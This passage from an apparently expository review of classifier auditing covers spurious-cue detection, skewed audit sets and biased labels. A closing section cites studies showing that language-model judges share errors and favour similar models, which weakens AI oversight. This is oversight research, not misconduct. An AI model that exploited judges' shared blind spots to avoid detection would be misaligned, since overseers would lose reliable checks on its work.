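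The CelebA result is less certain, because the difference between flagged and random concepts is 8.4 points and the random figure has a standard error of 17.9. The gain of 10.4 points is also small in absolute terms, about 19 men if the worst group is, as seems likely, the 180 blond men in the test set. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, or about 80 portraits. In the method's favour, Vitry and colleagues used their Waterbirds settings on CelebA unchanged.

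On Colored MNIST, suppressing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. Random suppression was worse each time, so the flagged directions were not arbitrary. Vitry and colleagues think that the directions mixed colour with shape, and that removing one also removed the other. A failed suppression therefore doesn't rule out a real spurious cue, since the flagged concepts did match one in these networks.

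Retraining does far better than suppression when group labels are available. Vitry and colleagues list published results for three retraining methods. *Just Train Twice*, which uses group labels only for tuning, reaches 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO reaches 91.4% and 88.9%. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, reaches 92.9% and 88.3%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with suppression's 63.8% and 53.8%, because the suppression test used a smaller Waterbirds network and CelebA training images with a stronger link between hair and gender. But those differences don't easily explain such a large gap. Suppression suits an auditor who can't retrain the network or doesn't yet know what to label.

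### Patch size, number of concepts and cues that the method misses

The errors can only rank concepts that the factorisation has already found. Vitry and colleagues tried many combinations of patch size and number of concepts on Waterbirds, and got the clearest background concept with patches about 50 pixels wide and at least ten concepts. Smaller patches held too little of the background to form a coherent concept. With too few concepts, the background shared a direction with something else.

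Using too many concepts can also make a cue harder to detect. On Colored MNIST, going well beyond nine did little to improve the match with colour, perhaps because the factorisation spread the colour over several directions, each of which might then score too low to be flagged. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't check which settings match it best, but can try several settings and see which flagged concepts recur. The autumn-leaves concept appeared in about half of the training runs on Waterbirds and the coastline in about a fifth, so a single run can easily miss such a cue.

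Cues that extend over a whole picture are harder to find. No single patch of a face shows gender, and the method instead found fragments such as make-up and hair length. Vitry and colleagues suggest combining patches of several sizes. A cue such as a change in overall brightness or a camera's colour balance might also be hard to find, since it affects every patch a little and may not stand out as a separate concept.

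A method from Fel and colleagues might separate a cue from an intrinsic feature that shares its direction. They found that distinct concepts tend to blend in a network's later layers, so they take the 10% of patches that activate a blended concept most and factorise those patches again at an earlier layer. For "long blond hair", this might yield one concept for length and another for colour. Vitry and colleagues mention the idea as future work. It would also make the scoring less reliable, because the network is not linear from an earlier layer to the output, and Fel and colleagues warn that gradients get noisier the farther the layer is from the output.

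The method can also miss a cue completely. In the version of Colored MNIST where most 9s are grey, it flagged no concept for that class in any run. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the networks treat grey as the default and recognise a 9 partly by its lack of a strong colour. If so, the cue is an absence, which non-negative concepts have no direction to represent. The method might also miss the cue when a classifier takes a missing hospital tag as evidence of health, although the tag itself could still turn up as a concept for the class "ill".

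Finally, the scores are unreliable when they are based on few errors. With five false negatives, a single picture changes E_FN by 0.2, which could move a concept across the threshold. Vitry and colleagues recommend adding stress tests or data from other sources if a network makes few mistakes on the audit set.

### Finding attention heads that carry a cue

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also uses errors to find a cue inside a network, but locates it in parts of the network rather than in directions. Its method, Locate-Then-Correct, applies to versions of CLIP built as vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and pass them through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different patches and add it to a running total. Since the final representation is a sum, one can calculate each head's direct contribution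 to a class score.

They first measure how far a head favours one class over the other:

V(head) = contribution to the score of class y − contribution to the score of the other class

For each picture, the method keeps only the head with the highest value. Averaging over a set of pictures then gives the share in which each head ranked first.

The comparison uses only cue-conflicting pictures, such as waterbirds on land, where a wrong prediction suggests that the background prevailed and a correct one that the bird did. If V_NW holds the shares for the wrong predictions and V_NC those for the correct ones, the spurious heads are:

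V_S = σ(V_NW − V_NC)

Here σ keeps only the heads whose difference exceeds a threshold of 1 divided by the number of heads that ranked first at least once. If ten heads did, the threshold is 0.1. A head that ranks first in 50% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the correct ones has a difference of 0.3, so it counts as spurious. Swapping the two terms in the subtraction gives the heads that carry information about the class itself.

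Yeo and colleagues thus compare errors with correct predictions that have the same relation to the cue, whereas Vitry and colleagues use no correct predictions in their score. The comparison by Yeo and colleagues requires somebody to know the cue, because otherwise they can't tell which pictures conflict with it. They either take the group labels as given or use CLIP to predict the background of each picture, and even that requires somebody to suspect the background. Their method therefore locates a suspected cue in the network but doesn't propose one, which the method of Vitry and colleagues can do.

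Restricting the comparison to conflicting pictures mattered most for the smallest of the three models. When Yeo and colleagues compared all of that model's wrong predictions with all its correct ones, they confused the class heads with the spurious heads, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after the correction was 15% instead of 73.3%. The two larger models were much less sensitive to the restriction.

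The correction replaces each spurious head's output with its average over the data, so the output is the same for every picture. It also strengthens the class heads along directions derived from written descriptions of how the classes differ. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, for the three sizes of CLIP.

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
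| Spurious heads averaged out | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, with CLIP's guesses as group labels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Both, applied to random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

The second row is the most relevant to an audit because it tests whether the heads identified from the errors carry the cue. Averaging out those heads gained between 7 and 13 points. Most of the full improvement came from strengthening the class heads, which may help the model recognise birds without showing much about its use of the background. Changing random heads did badly, so the choice of heads clearly matters.

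The evidence on gender is more mixed. Using generated pictures of people at work, Yeo and colleagues looked at the ten occupations where CLIP's accuracy differed most between men and women. The full correction reduced the average gap from 74.0 to 10.0 points for the smallest model and from 67.7 to 27.4 for the largest. Applying the same correction to random heads reduced the gap to 30.5 for the smallest model and 33.4 for the largest. Most of the improvement in the largest model therefore depended little on which heads were corrected.

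They also tried the heads from Waterbirds on photographs of animals in unusual habitats, such as polar bears on grass, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The heads that encode the link between water and waterbirds may not be the ones that encode the link between snow and polar bears.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Yeo and colleagues asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird and looked for the heads behind its correct answers. These heads differed from the "spurious" ones, and removing them damaged background recognition much more. The errors had apparently identified heads that connect the background with the type of bird. That connection is closer to what an auditor wants to know than where the network represents water. For gender and occupation, however, the two sets of heads were the same.

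*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for spurious concepts in a vision transformer without using the classifier's errors. It maps how strongly the network's weights connect its concepts. Starting from the concept with the most influence on a class, it treats another concept as spurious if the two are rarely active together but strongly connected. It counts concepts as causal if they are often active together and the model relies on them. By that rule, water that appears behind 95% of waterbirds could be counted as causal, even though the classifier's errors on waterbirds in forests would suggest that it is spurious.

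Testing heads one at a time can miss a cue that several of them carry. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head that directs about a third of its attention to annotation marks on chest X-rays. In two separately trained diagnostic classifiers, switching this head off had no more effect on X-rays with marks than on those without. The paper attributes this to other heads carrying the same information. But a head can attend to a mark without the diagnosis depending on the mark, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Editing the marks out of the X-rays and checking whether the diagnoses change would be a more direct test.

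## What happens when the audit set has the same cue-label correlation as the training data?

Auditors often take their examples from the same collection as the training data. If 95% of the waterbirds in that collection are on water, the same will be true of the audit set, so it will contain few of the pictures that would expose the classifier's reliance on the water. How much this matters depends on how the auditor uses the errors. We assume here that the labels are correct, since wrong labels cause a separate problem.

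### How many of the errors are informative?

Bayes' rule gave the informative share of false negatives earlier. With c for the share of a class's members that lack the cue, and m₀ and m₁ again for the miss rates without and with it, the formula is:

informative share of false negatives = c·m₀ ÷ [c·m₀ + (1 − c)·m₁]

For false positives, c is the share of non-members that have the cue. The false-positive rate with the cue, f₁, replaces m₀, and the rate without it, f₀, replaces m₁.

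Most false negatives are informative only if m₀ ÷ m₁ is greater than (1 − c) ÷ c. In a balanced audit set, m₀ only has to be larger than m₁. At 95% correlation, m₀ has to be more than 19 times m₁.

The next table uses the classifier from the earlier worked example, which misclassifies 40% of cue-conflicting pictures and 2% of cue-aligned ones. Each audit set has 1,000 pictures, half of them waterbirds, and the sets differ only in their share of cue-aligned pictures.

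| Aligned pictures | Expected errors | Informative errors | Informative share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 210 | 200 | 95% | 79.0% |
| 80% | 96 | 80 | 83% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 58 | 40 | 69% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 39 | 20 | 51% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 24 | 4 | 17% | 97.6% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0% | 98.0% |

At 95%, the auditor gets 39 errors instead of 210, and only 20 of them are informative, instead of 200. The classifier's measured accuracy is also much higher, although the classifier is the same in every row.

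### Dilution and small cells

Methods that average over all the errors, such as the bias score Vitry and colleagues use to rank concepts inside a network, dilute the informative errors. With two classes, a concept that tracks the cue perfectly scores roughly the average of the two informative shares. That is 0.95 on the balanced set but 0.51 on the set with 95% correlation, below their threshold of 0.55. A legitimate concept that is equally common in false negatives and false positives would score 0.50, so the auditor could hardly tell the two apart.

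An auditor avoids dilution by labeling the cue in each image and comparing errors with correct predictions of the same class. Among the 500 waterbirds at 95% correlation, the classifier should miss 10 of the 25 on land and 9.5 of the 475 on water. The odds ratio is (10 ÷ 9.5) ÷ (15 ÷ 465.5), or about 33, the same as in the balanced set.

The trouble is that the miss rate on land now depends on 25 birds. If n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of members without and with the cue, then:

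standard error of the difference in miss rates = √[m₀(1 − m₀)/n₀ + m₁(1 − m₁)/n₁]

This comes to about 0.03 for the balanced set and 0.10 for the skewed one. A difference of 0.38 still stands out. But if the classifier relied on the water less and missed 12% of the waterbirds on land, the auditor would expect only 3 misses among the 25 such birds in the skewed set. There is an 18% chance of seeing at most one, which would look like no effect. The balanced set would give about 30 misses among 250.

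The odds ratio loses less precision in the original example. Its 95% confidence interval widens only from about 13–82 to about 12–91, because the balanced set also has a small cell (the five false negatives on water).

### One classifier, three audit sets

Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, measured how much a classifier's results can depend on the choice of held-out data. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. In the training data, 95% of the healthy X-rays showed women and 95% of those with effusion showed men. They tested the network on X-rays with the same correlation between sex and effusion, no correlation, and the inverse correlation.

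AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 98.5% on X-rays with the same correlation as the training data, 80.5% on X-rays with no correlation and 45.8% on X-rays with the correlation inverted. An auditor who had only the first set would think the network was almost perfect.

In a simpler experiment, a network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the cue. Its accuracy was 98.2% with the same correlation as in training, 86.4% with none and 79.3% with the inverted one. If the error rates for conflicting and aligned digits were the same in every set, the highest and lowest accuracies imply that the network got about 22% of the conflicting digits wrong and under 1% of the aligned ones. An auditor would then find about 18 errors per 1,000 digits in the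 set with the same correlation, roughly 60% of them informative, and about 207 in the inverted set, nearly all informative. These estimates are rough because the digits with the same correlation came from the training collection and the others from separate test data.

### Does the bias score still work on a biased audit set?

Vitry and colleagues tested their score on ten-class Colored MNIST. They trained networks on images in which each digit had its usual colour 95% of the time, then audited them with three versions of the held-out digits. In the "biased" version, the colours followed the training pattern. In the "unbiased" version, every combination of digit and colour was equally likely. In the "shifted" version, the digits had different usual colours.

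The next table shows how many concepts they flagged per network and how closely the concepts matched the colours, measured by the average Matthews correlation over statistically significant pairs of concept and colour.

| Audit set | Flagged concepts | Match, flagged | Match, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Unbiased | 5.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Shifted | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

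The score still worked with the biased set, since the flagged concepts matched the colours better than the unflagged ones. But Vitry and colleagues report weaker confidence with this set, which they attribute to the shortage of informative errors. The table fits that explanation, since the unflagged concepts matched the colours more closely with the biased set than with the other two, perhaps because dilution pushed some colour concepts below the threshold. The matches vary a lot between concepts, so the differences between audit sets are only suggestive.

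The method had ten colours to find in each network, one for each digit, so it missed several even with the unbiased set. The shifted set gave the clearest contrast but the fewest flagged concepts. It never led the method to flag a concept for the digit 3, which was usually yellow in training and red in the audit.

Using a biased audit set did not make the method falsely identify colour as a cue in networks trained without a colour cue. For these networks, the method flagged slightly fewer concepts on average with the biased set (1.4) than with the unbiased one (2.1), and the flagged concepts had almost no association with colour (0.03 and 0.04). This matches the formula's prediction. If a classifier ignores the cue, m₀ equals m₁, and the informative share of its false negatives is c, which is 5% in a set with 95% correlation.

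The harm from suppressing the flagged concepts is a poor measure of the audit set's quality. The harm was greatest with the unbiased set, where the method flagged the most concepts, and smallest with the shifted set, where it flagged the fewest. It may therefore depend mainly on the number of directions removed.

### Which audit set did the Waterbirds experiment use?

Vitry and colleagues also describe their Waterbirds audit set as biased, but this is doubtful because they took the pictures from the validation split, which is balanced in the standard version of the dataset. A biased audit set would make their gain of 17.9 percentage points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds strong evidence that the method works under difficult conditions.

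Sagawa and colleagues made that split by setting aside a random 20% of the training birds and placing half of each class on land and half on water. They balanced the backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure, and they warn that a validation set made in the usual way would be skewed. Konforti and colleagues did not use the official split because it lacks the correlation between class and background. Vitry and colleagues give a correlation of 0.95 for training and 0.5 for testing, but they give no figure for validation and don't mention rebuilding the split.

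If the Waterbirds experiment used the standard split, its result shows what the method can do with a balanced audit set. That set would have had more than 130 waterbirds on land, while a set of the same size with the training proportions would have had about 14.

The CelebA audit set is more likely to be skewed, because Sagawa and colleagues could not create extra portraits of blond men the way they could create extra images of waterbirds on land. The gain on CelebA was smaller and less certain, though this may be because gender is spread over the whole face. Colored MNIST is therefore the only clear test of the score on an audit set that has the same correlation as the training data.

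Enriched audit sets are common in this research. Liu and colleagues made sure that 20% of every test set came from the group on which their X-ray classifier did badly. An auditor with ordinary held-out data may have a much smaller share of such cases and should expect worse results than the published ones.

### Perfect correlation

If every waterbird in the audit set is on water and every landbird is on land, c is zero and no error can be informative. A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background could both get every picture right. Even if they make errors, the auditor has no waterbirds on land to estimate m₀ and no landbirds on water to estimate f₁, and more pictures from the same source would not help.

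The bias score would even suggest that the classifier doesn't rely on water. Every false negative would contain water and every false positive would lack it, so a concept that tracked water perfectly would score zero.

Won et al. (2025) created this situation in *SpurBreast* with real breast MRI scans. They set aside 150 randomly chosen patients for testing, then divided the others so that, in both the training and the validation data, all the images with a tumour had one property and all the images without a tumour had another. In one version the property was the patient's ethnicity. A classifier that learned to detect the property instead of the tumour could do very well on the validation data, and the problem would show up only on the test patients.

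An auditor in this position can at least measure the risk. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, examine the data without using a classifier's errors. For each recorded attribute, they calculate two quantities:

- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, measured as mutual information (the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other).
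- Detectability is how well a newly trained model can infer the attribute from the input.

An attribute with high values on both measures is a possible shortcut. In a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, the year of collection and the original image height and width, which can identify the camera or the clinic, had the highest combined values.

To estimate how badly a classifier could do if it relied on a spurious cue, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark to the inputs and link it to the label with a chosen strength. They train a classifier on this data and test it on inputs where the link is reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest attributes in the skin-lesion data, AUROC fell by about 20 percentage points. This doesn't show whether the audited classifier relies on any of these attributes, and the method only covers recorded attributes.

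### When the classifier makes few errors

Informative errors can also be scarce because the classifier rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it gets only 2% of conflicting pictures and 0.1% of aligned pictures wrong. In a balanced audit set of 1,000 pictures, the auditor would expect 10 informative errors and perhaps one other. The share of errors that are informative is as high as in the original example, but there are too few errors to cluster or score reliably. Adding more pictures of the same kind would fix this, whereas in a skewed set it would make the estimates more precise without raising the share of informative errors.

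Methods that retrain a model on its own mistakes have a different problem when the error rate is low. Ravuru and Srivastava left *Just Train Twice* out of their tests on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic, because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for the method to work. BERT's accuracy on the test comments was 92.6%, so the 3% is probably its error rate on the training comments, which the method uses.

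There are about 269,000 training comments, so 3% would be about 8,000 errors, which is plenty for an auditor to study even if it is too small a share for retraining. Despite its low error rate, the model was only 59.0% accurate on the worst combination of toxicity and the identity mentioned in the comment.

A classifier may make no errors on its training examples, leaving none to audit. Sagawa and colleagues' network, trained in the ordinary way, classified every Waterbirds training picture correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but had poor worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

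### Collecting more conflicting examples

The simplest remedy is a larger audit set, but it is expensive. At 95% correlation, an auditor who wants 250 waterbirds on land needs 5,000 waterbirds, ten times as many as in the balanced example. A developer who hasn't yet trained the classifier can hold out more of the existing data. Sagawa and colleagues did this with MNLI, reducing the training set's share of the sentence pairs from the standard 90% or so to 50% so that the validation and test sets would have enough examples from rare groups. This leaves less data for training the model.

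Searching for pictures of waterbirds on land takes much less work, but somebody first has to suspect that the classifier relies on the background. The new pictures may also differ in other ways. For example, birds in trail camera pictures might be blurred, and the classifier might miss them because of the blur. The auditor should also collect some pictures of waterbirds on water from the same source for comparison.

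Data from another hospital or region may break a correlation that nobody has noticed. But many things usually change at once, so it will take the auditor more work to find out which change caused the errors.

### Why reweighting cannot create missing examples

An auditor who has labeled the cue in each picture can balance a skewed set by discarding aligned pictures. From the 1,000 pictures at 95% correlation, they would keep all 50 conflicting pictures and 50 aligned ones, and would expect 20 informative errors and one other. Other errors would no longer dilute the informative ones, but the estimated miss rate on land would still come from the same 25 birds, so its standard error would still be about 0.10.

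Giving each conflicting picture a weight of 19 has a similar effect. The 10 missed waterbirds on land then count as 190, compared with 9.5 for those missed on water, so about 95% of the weighted false negatives are informative. But weighting also multiplies random variation. The classifier could easily have missed 7 or 13 of the 25 waterbirds on land by chance, which would have made the weighted count 133 or 247. Weighting doesn't help if the audit set has no waterbirds on land.

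Copying rare examples can help in training, but it would add no new patients to an audit. Müller and colleagues had 546 training X-rays in each conflicting group and 10,400 in each aligned group. When they balanced the groups by sampling the conflicting X-rays repeatedly, the network's AUROC on uncorrelated test data rose from 80.5% to 90.0%.

An inverted audit set gives many more informative errors if enough conflicting pictures exist. With 950 conflicting pictures and 50 aligned ones, the classifier in the worked example would make about 380 informative errors and one other error. But the auditor has to find the 950 conflicting pictures, and accuracy on this set would be a poor estimate of the classifier's performance in ordinary use.

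### Stress tests with generated pictures

*ConceptDrift* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) argues that error-based methods assume the validation set can expose every bias, and that real data rarely guarantee this. *Say My Name* (2024) notes that Bias-to-Text, the keyword method, requires a validation set known to contain examples that conflict with the bias. ImageNet has only about 50 validation images per class, so many unusual combinations of cue and class are probably missing.

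Păduraru and colleagues look for cues in the classifier's weights instead. They train a single layer on top of CLIP's representations of the pictures, starting each class's weights at CLIP's representation of the class name. They use a language model and a dictionary of related words to remove concepts that belong to the classes themselves. The candidate cues for a class are the remaining concepts that are closest to its final weights, relative to the weights of other classes.

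They then use an image generator to create the missing conflicting pictures, 1,000 for each description. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all the pictures of a peafowl alone. When the description also included firemen, it recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of the pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". It recognised 99.8% of pictures of a Bernese mountain dog. When shrimp and pasta were nearby, it recognised the dog in 10.6% and labelled 37.2% "American lobster".

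The rise in the wrong label is better evidence than the fall in the right one, because adding anything to a picture can make the animal smaller or partly hide it. The generator may also draw a fire truck behind the firemen, in which case the label "fire truck" would not be a mistake caused by a cue. Someone should check a sample of the pictures for this. Real photographs are still needed to measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

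### Near-misses

An auditor who finds few errors can also study correct predictions that were nearly wrong. In the earlier points example, where a picture needs 10 points to count as a waterbird, the mallard gets 16 on a lake and 12 in a forest. The classifier is right both times, but the mallard in the forest is closer to the threshold. Conflicting examples should therefore be more common among the nearly wrong predictions than in the audit set as a whole.

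*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) applies this idea even to networks that classify all their training pictures correctly. For each class, the method selects the pictures whose raw score is close to zero. Class members that score just above zero often lack the cue, and non-members that score just below zero often have it.

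In an example with simple shapes, squares tended to appear on the left in training. The six pictures with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares and showed no sign of the link with position. Of six random pictures with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left and two were squares that were not on the left.

However, mislabelled and ambiguous pictures also score near zero. O'Mahony and colleagues removed pictures whose labels a second model disputed, then grouped the rest. For blond hair in CelebA, one group had hair between blond and brown, another had problems such as poor lighting, and only the third showed the link with gender. Retraining the last layer on pictures selected this way raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds, so the selection must have captured many useful conflicting examples.

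Disturbing the inputs can also reveal fragile predictions. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applies the same fixed change to every training picture and records which predictions flip. Predictions flip far more often on pictures whose cue conflicts with the label. Kumar attributes this to the network classifying the aligned pictures by a shared rule but fitting the conflicting ones individually. Rebalancing the training data with the detected pictures raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

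Kumar's method needs no cue labels and runs the network only twice per picture. But an auditor with a frozen model often has no access to the training pictures. The explanation for why the method works may not carry over to an audit set, because the network has never fitted those pictures individually. Predictions on mislabelled training pictures might also flip easily, since the network would have to memorise those pictures too.

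## What happens when the audit labels contain the same bias?

A skewed audit set has too few pictures that conflict with the cue, but its labels still show which answers are wrong. Biased labels can hide mistakes even when such pictures are plentiful. An annotator working from small thumbnails may have labelled every bird on a lake a waterbird, or a developer may have labelled the pictures with a model that does the same. If the classifier also relies on the water, many of its mistakes will match the labels and won't be counted as errors.

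If the classifier and the labeller both call a sparrow by a lake a waterbird, the audit counts the classifier's false positive as a correct answer. If only the labeller calls it a waterbird, the audit counts the classifier's correct answer as a false negative. Shared mistakes therefore hide evidence that the classifier relies on the cue, while mistakes that only the labeller makes create misleading evidence.

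### How shared mistakes disappear

In the earlier worked example, with 250 pictures in each group, the classifier mistook 100 landbirds on water for waterbirds. If the labeller makes the same mistake on 80 of those 100, only 20 false positives on water remain visible. The table assumes that the labeller also mislabels 80 of the 100 waterbirds on land that the classifier missed, and makes no other mistakes.

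| | Correct labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on water | 100 | 20 |
| False positives on land | 5 | 5 |
| False negatives on land | 100 | 20 |
| False negatives on water | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 95% |
| Miss rate on land | 40% | 12% |
| Odds ratio for a missing cue | 33 | 9 |

40 of the 50 visible errors are informative, so they still point to the water, but the classifier appears to rely on it much less than it does. If the labeller made all 200 informative errors too, none of them would be visible and the classifier's accuracy would appear to be 99%.

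More data with the same label bias would not help. With 10,000 pictures, the auditor would see 200 false positives on water instead of 20, but another 800 would count as correct. The estimated miss rate on land would become more precise but would settle at 12% instead of 40%.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that a classifier usually looks less accurate than it is when the label errors are unrelated to its own errors, and more accurate when the two are strongly correlated. In one of Foody's simulations, with two classes of equal size, the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and 30% of the labels are wrong, all on cases that the classifier also gets wrong. The classifier's real error rate is 50%, but its apparent error rate is only 20%.

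Audit labels can hide most of a classifier's false negatives even when their errors are only moderately correlated with the classifier's. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test detects 80% of real cases and the reference test detects 50%. If their results on real cases have a correlation of 0.4, the first test appears to detect 96% when scored against the reference, so it seems to miss 4% of cases instead of 20%.

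### When the labels are worse than the classifier

If the audit labels contain more errors than the classifier's answers, the audit can suggest that the classifier relies on a cue it doesn't use. Suppose a classifier ignores the background and gets 5 of the 250 pictures in each group wrong. The labeller relies on the background and mislabels 100 of the landbirds on water and 100 of the waterbirds on land, independently of the classifier's errors. The classifier's correct answers on those mislabelled pictures count as errors, so it appears to rely on the background.

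The classifier correctly identifies about 98 of the 100 mislabelled landbirds on water, but the audit counts all 98 as missed waterbirds. Among the pictures labelled "waterbird", the classifier now appears to miss 103 of 350 on water (29%) and 3 of 150 on land (2%). An auditor would conclude that it uses land as a cue for waterbirds, even though it ignores the background. Its accuracy would appear to be 79% instead of 98%.

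The auditor could catch this by looking at the pictures, because nearly all the "missed waterbirds" on water are landbirds. The hidden errors in the first example are harder to find because they don't appear on any list of errors.

### Biased labels in mammography

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of wrong labels by adding them to a large collection of mammograms, taken on machines from three manufacturers. Radiologists grade breast density from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and the network had to separate A and B from C and D. In each experiment, Stanley and colleagues chose one manufacturer and, among the density C patients scanned on its machines, relabelled every image of 30% of them as "not dense". They also did this with a random third of all the images.

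Stanley and colleagues set the threshold above which an image counts as dense so that the false-positive rate was 10% on a validation set with either correct or biased labels. They then tested the network on images with correct labels. The table shows the percentage of dense images in the affected subgroup that the network detected.

| Affected subgroup | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
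|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5 | 89.8 | 51.8 |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3 | 75.0 | 72.8 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6 | 91.0 | 82.6 |

The Hologic network still separated dense from non-dense images well, as the 89.8% shows, but the wrong labels pushed its threshold too high. They moved about 23,000 dense Hologic images into a "not dense" group of about 85,500, making up roughly 21% of the enlarged group. Each mislabeled image that the network correctly identified as dense counted as a false positive. To keep the apparent false-positive rate at 10%, the threshold had to rise until the network detected only about half of the mislabeled images. The real false-positive rate for Hologic fell to 1.2%, and the network missed 48% of the dense images. Detection also fell for the other two manufacturers, to 82.8% for GE and 84.4% for Fujifilm.

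A network can identify the manufacturer, such as Fujifilm or GE, from an image almost perfectly, so this network could learn that dense-looking Fujifilm images are often labeled "not dense". It missed a quarter of those images even when its threshold was set using correct labels. It had apparently learned to use the manufacturer as a cue, and an auditor whose labels had the same bias would count some of those misses as correct.

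Stanley and colleagues simulated only one rate and one direction of mislabelling, and assumed the original labels were correct. They did not try to find the cue from the errors. But their experiment shows that biased labels can damage a classifier after training, when somebody uses them to choose its threshold.

Biased labels can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) studied a network that outlines breast tumours. The gap between age groups looked 40% larger when the network's outlines were compared with machine-made outlines instead of experts'.

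In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) found almost the opposite in neck scans. They scored the same outlines against experts' labels and labels from a model trained on some of the same expert data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score rose from 0.897 with the experts' labels to 0.973 with the model's. The gap between age groups shrank from 2.7 to 0.6 points out of 100, but scores also varied much less within each group, so 11 of 63 statistical tests became significant, up from none. They recommend being suspicious of labels that a model matches much more closely and consistently than it matches experts' labels.

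### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many developers now have language models label their data. If one labels the audit set for another model, how well the audit works depends on how often both make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

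Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the others. Less accurate models looked better than they were, because wrong answers they shared with the marking model counted as correct. More accurate models looked worse than they were, because the marking model marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The same two effects appear in the bird examples.

With two classes, any two wrong answers match automatically, so the important question is how often the models are wrong on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that takes accuracy into account:

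similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models give to each answer. A similarity of 0 means the two models agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also deserve higher scores, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable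 ones made more similar mistakes. These results are correlations, and the researchers could not make a model less similar to a judge while keeping its ability the same.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. One can convert this into hidden errors. If a classifier and a labeller both have error rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, then with two classes:

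share of the classifier's errors that the labeller repeats = e + ρ(1 − e)

For an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, this gives about 60%. With independent errors it would be 8%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, come closest to an audit of a classifier. They studied Jev, a classifier that rates texts against written criteria, and took its 84 most confident errors on criteria with ordered levels. Three language models rated the same texts, and 96.0% of their ratings repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often the language models gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the shares were 86.5% and 47.9%. An auditor who used these language models as labellers would therefore miss most of the classifiers' most confident errors.

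None of this proves that the models use the same cue. They could also fail together because the questions are hard, because they learned the same falsehood in training, or because the reference answer is wrong. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, the correlation hardly changed on one of their two data sets and fell slightly on the other, but they did not identify what caused it. In the Jev study, 72 of the confident errors had several human raters, and the raters had disagreed about 62 of them, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

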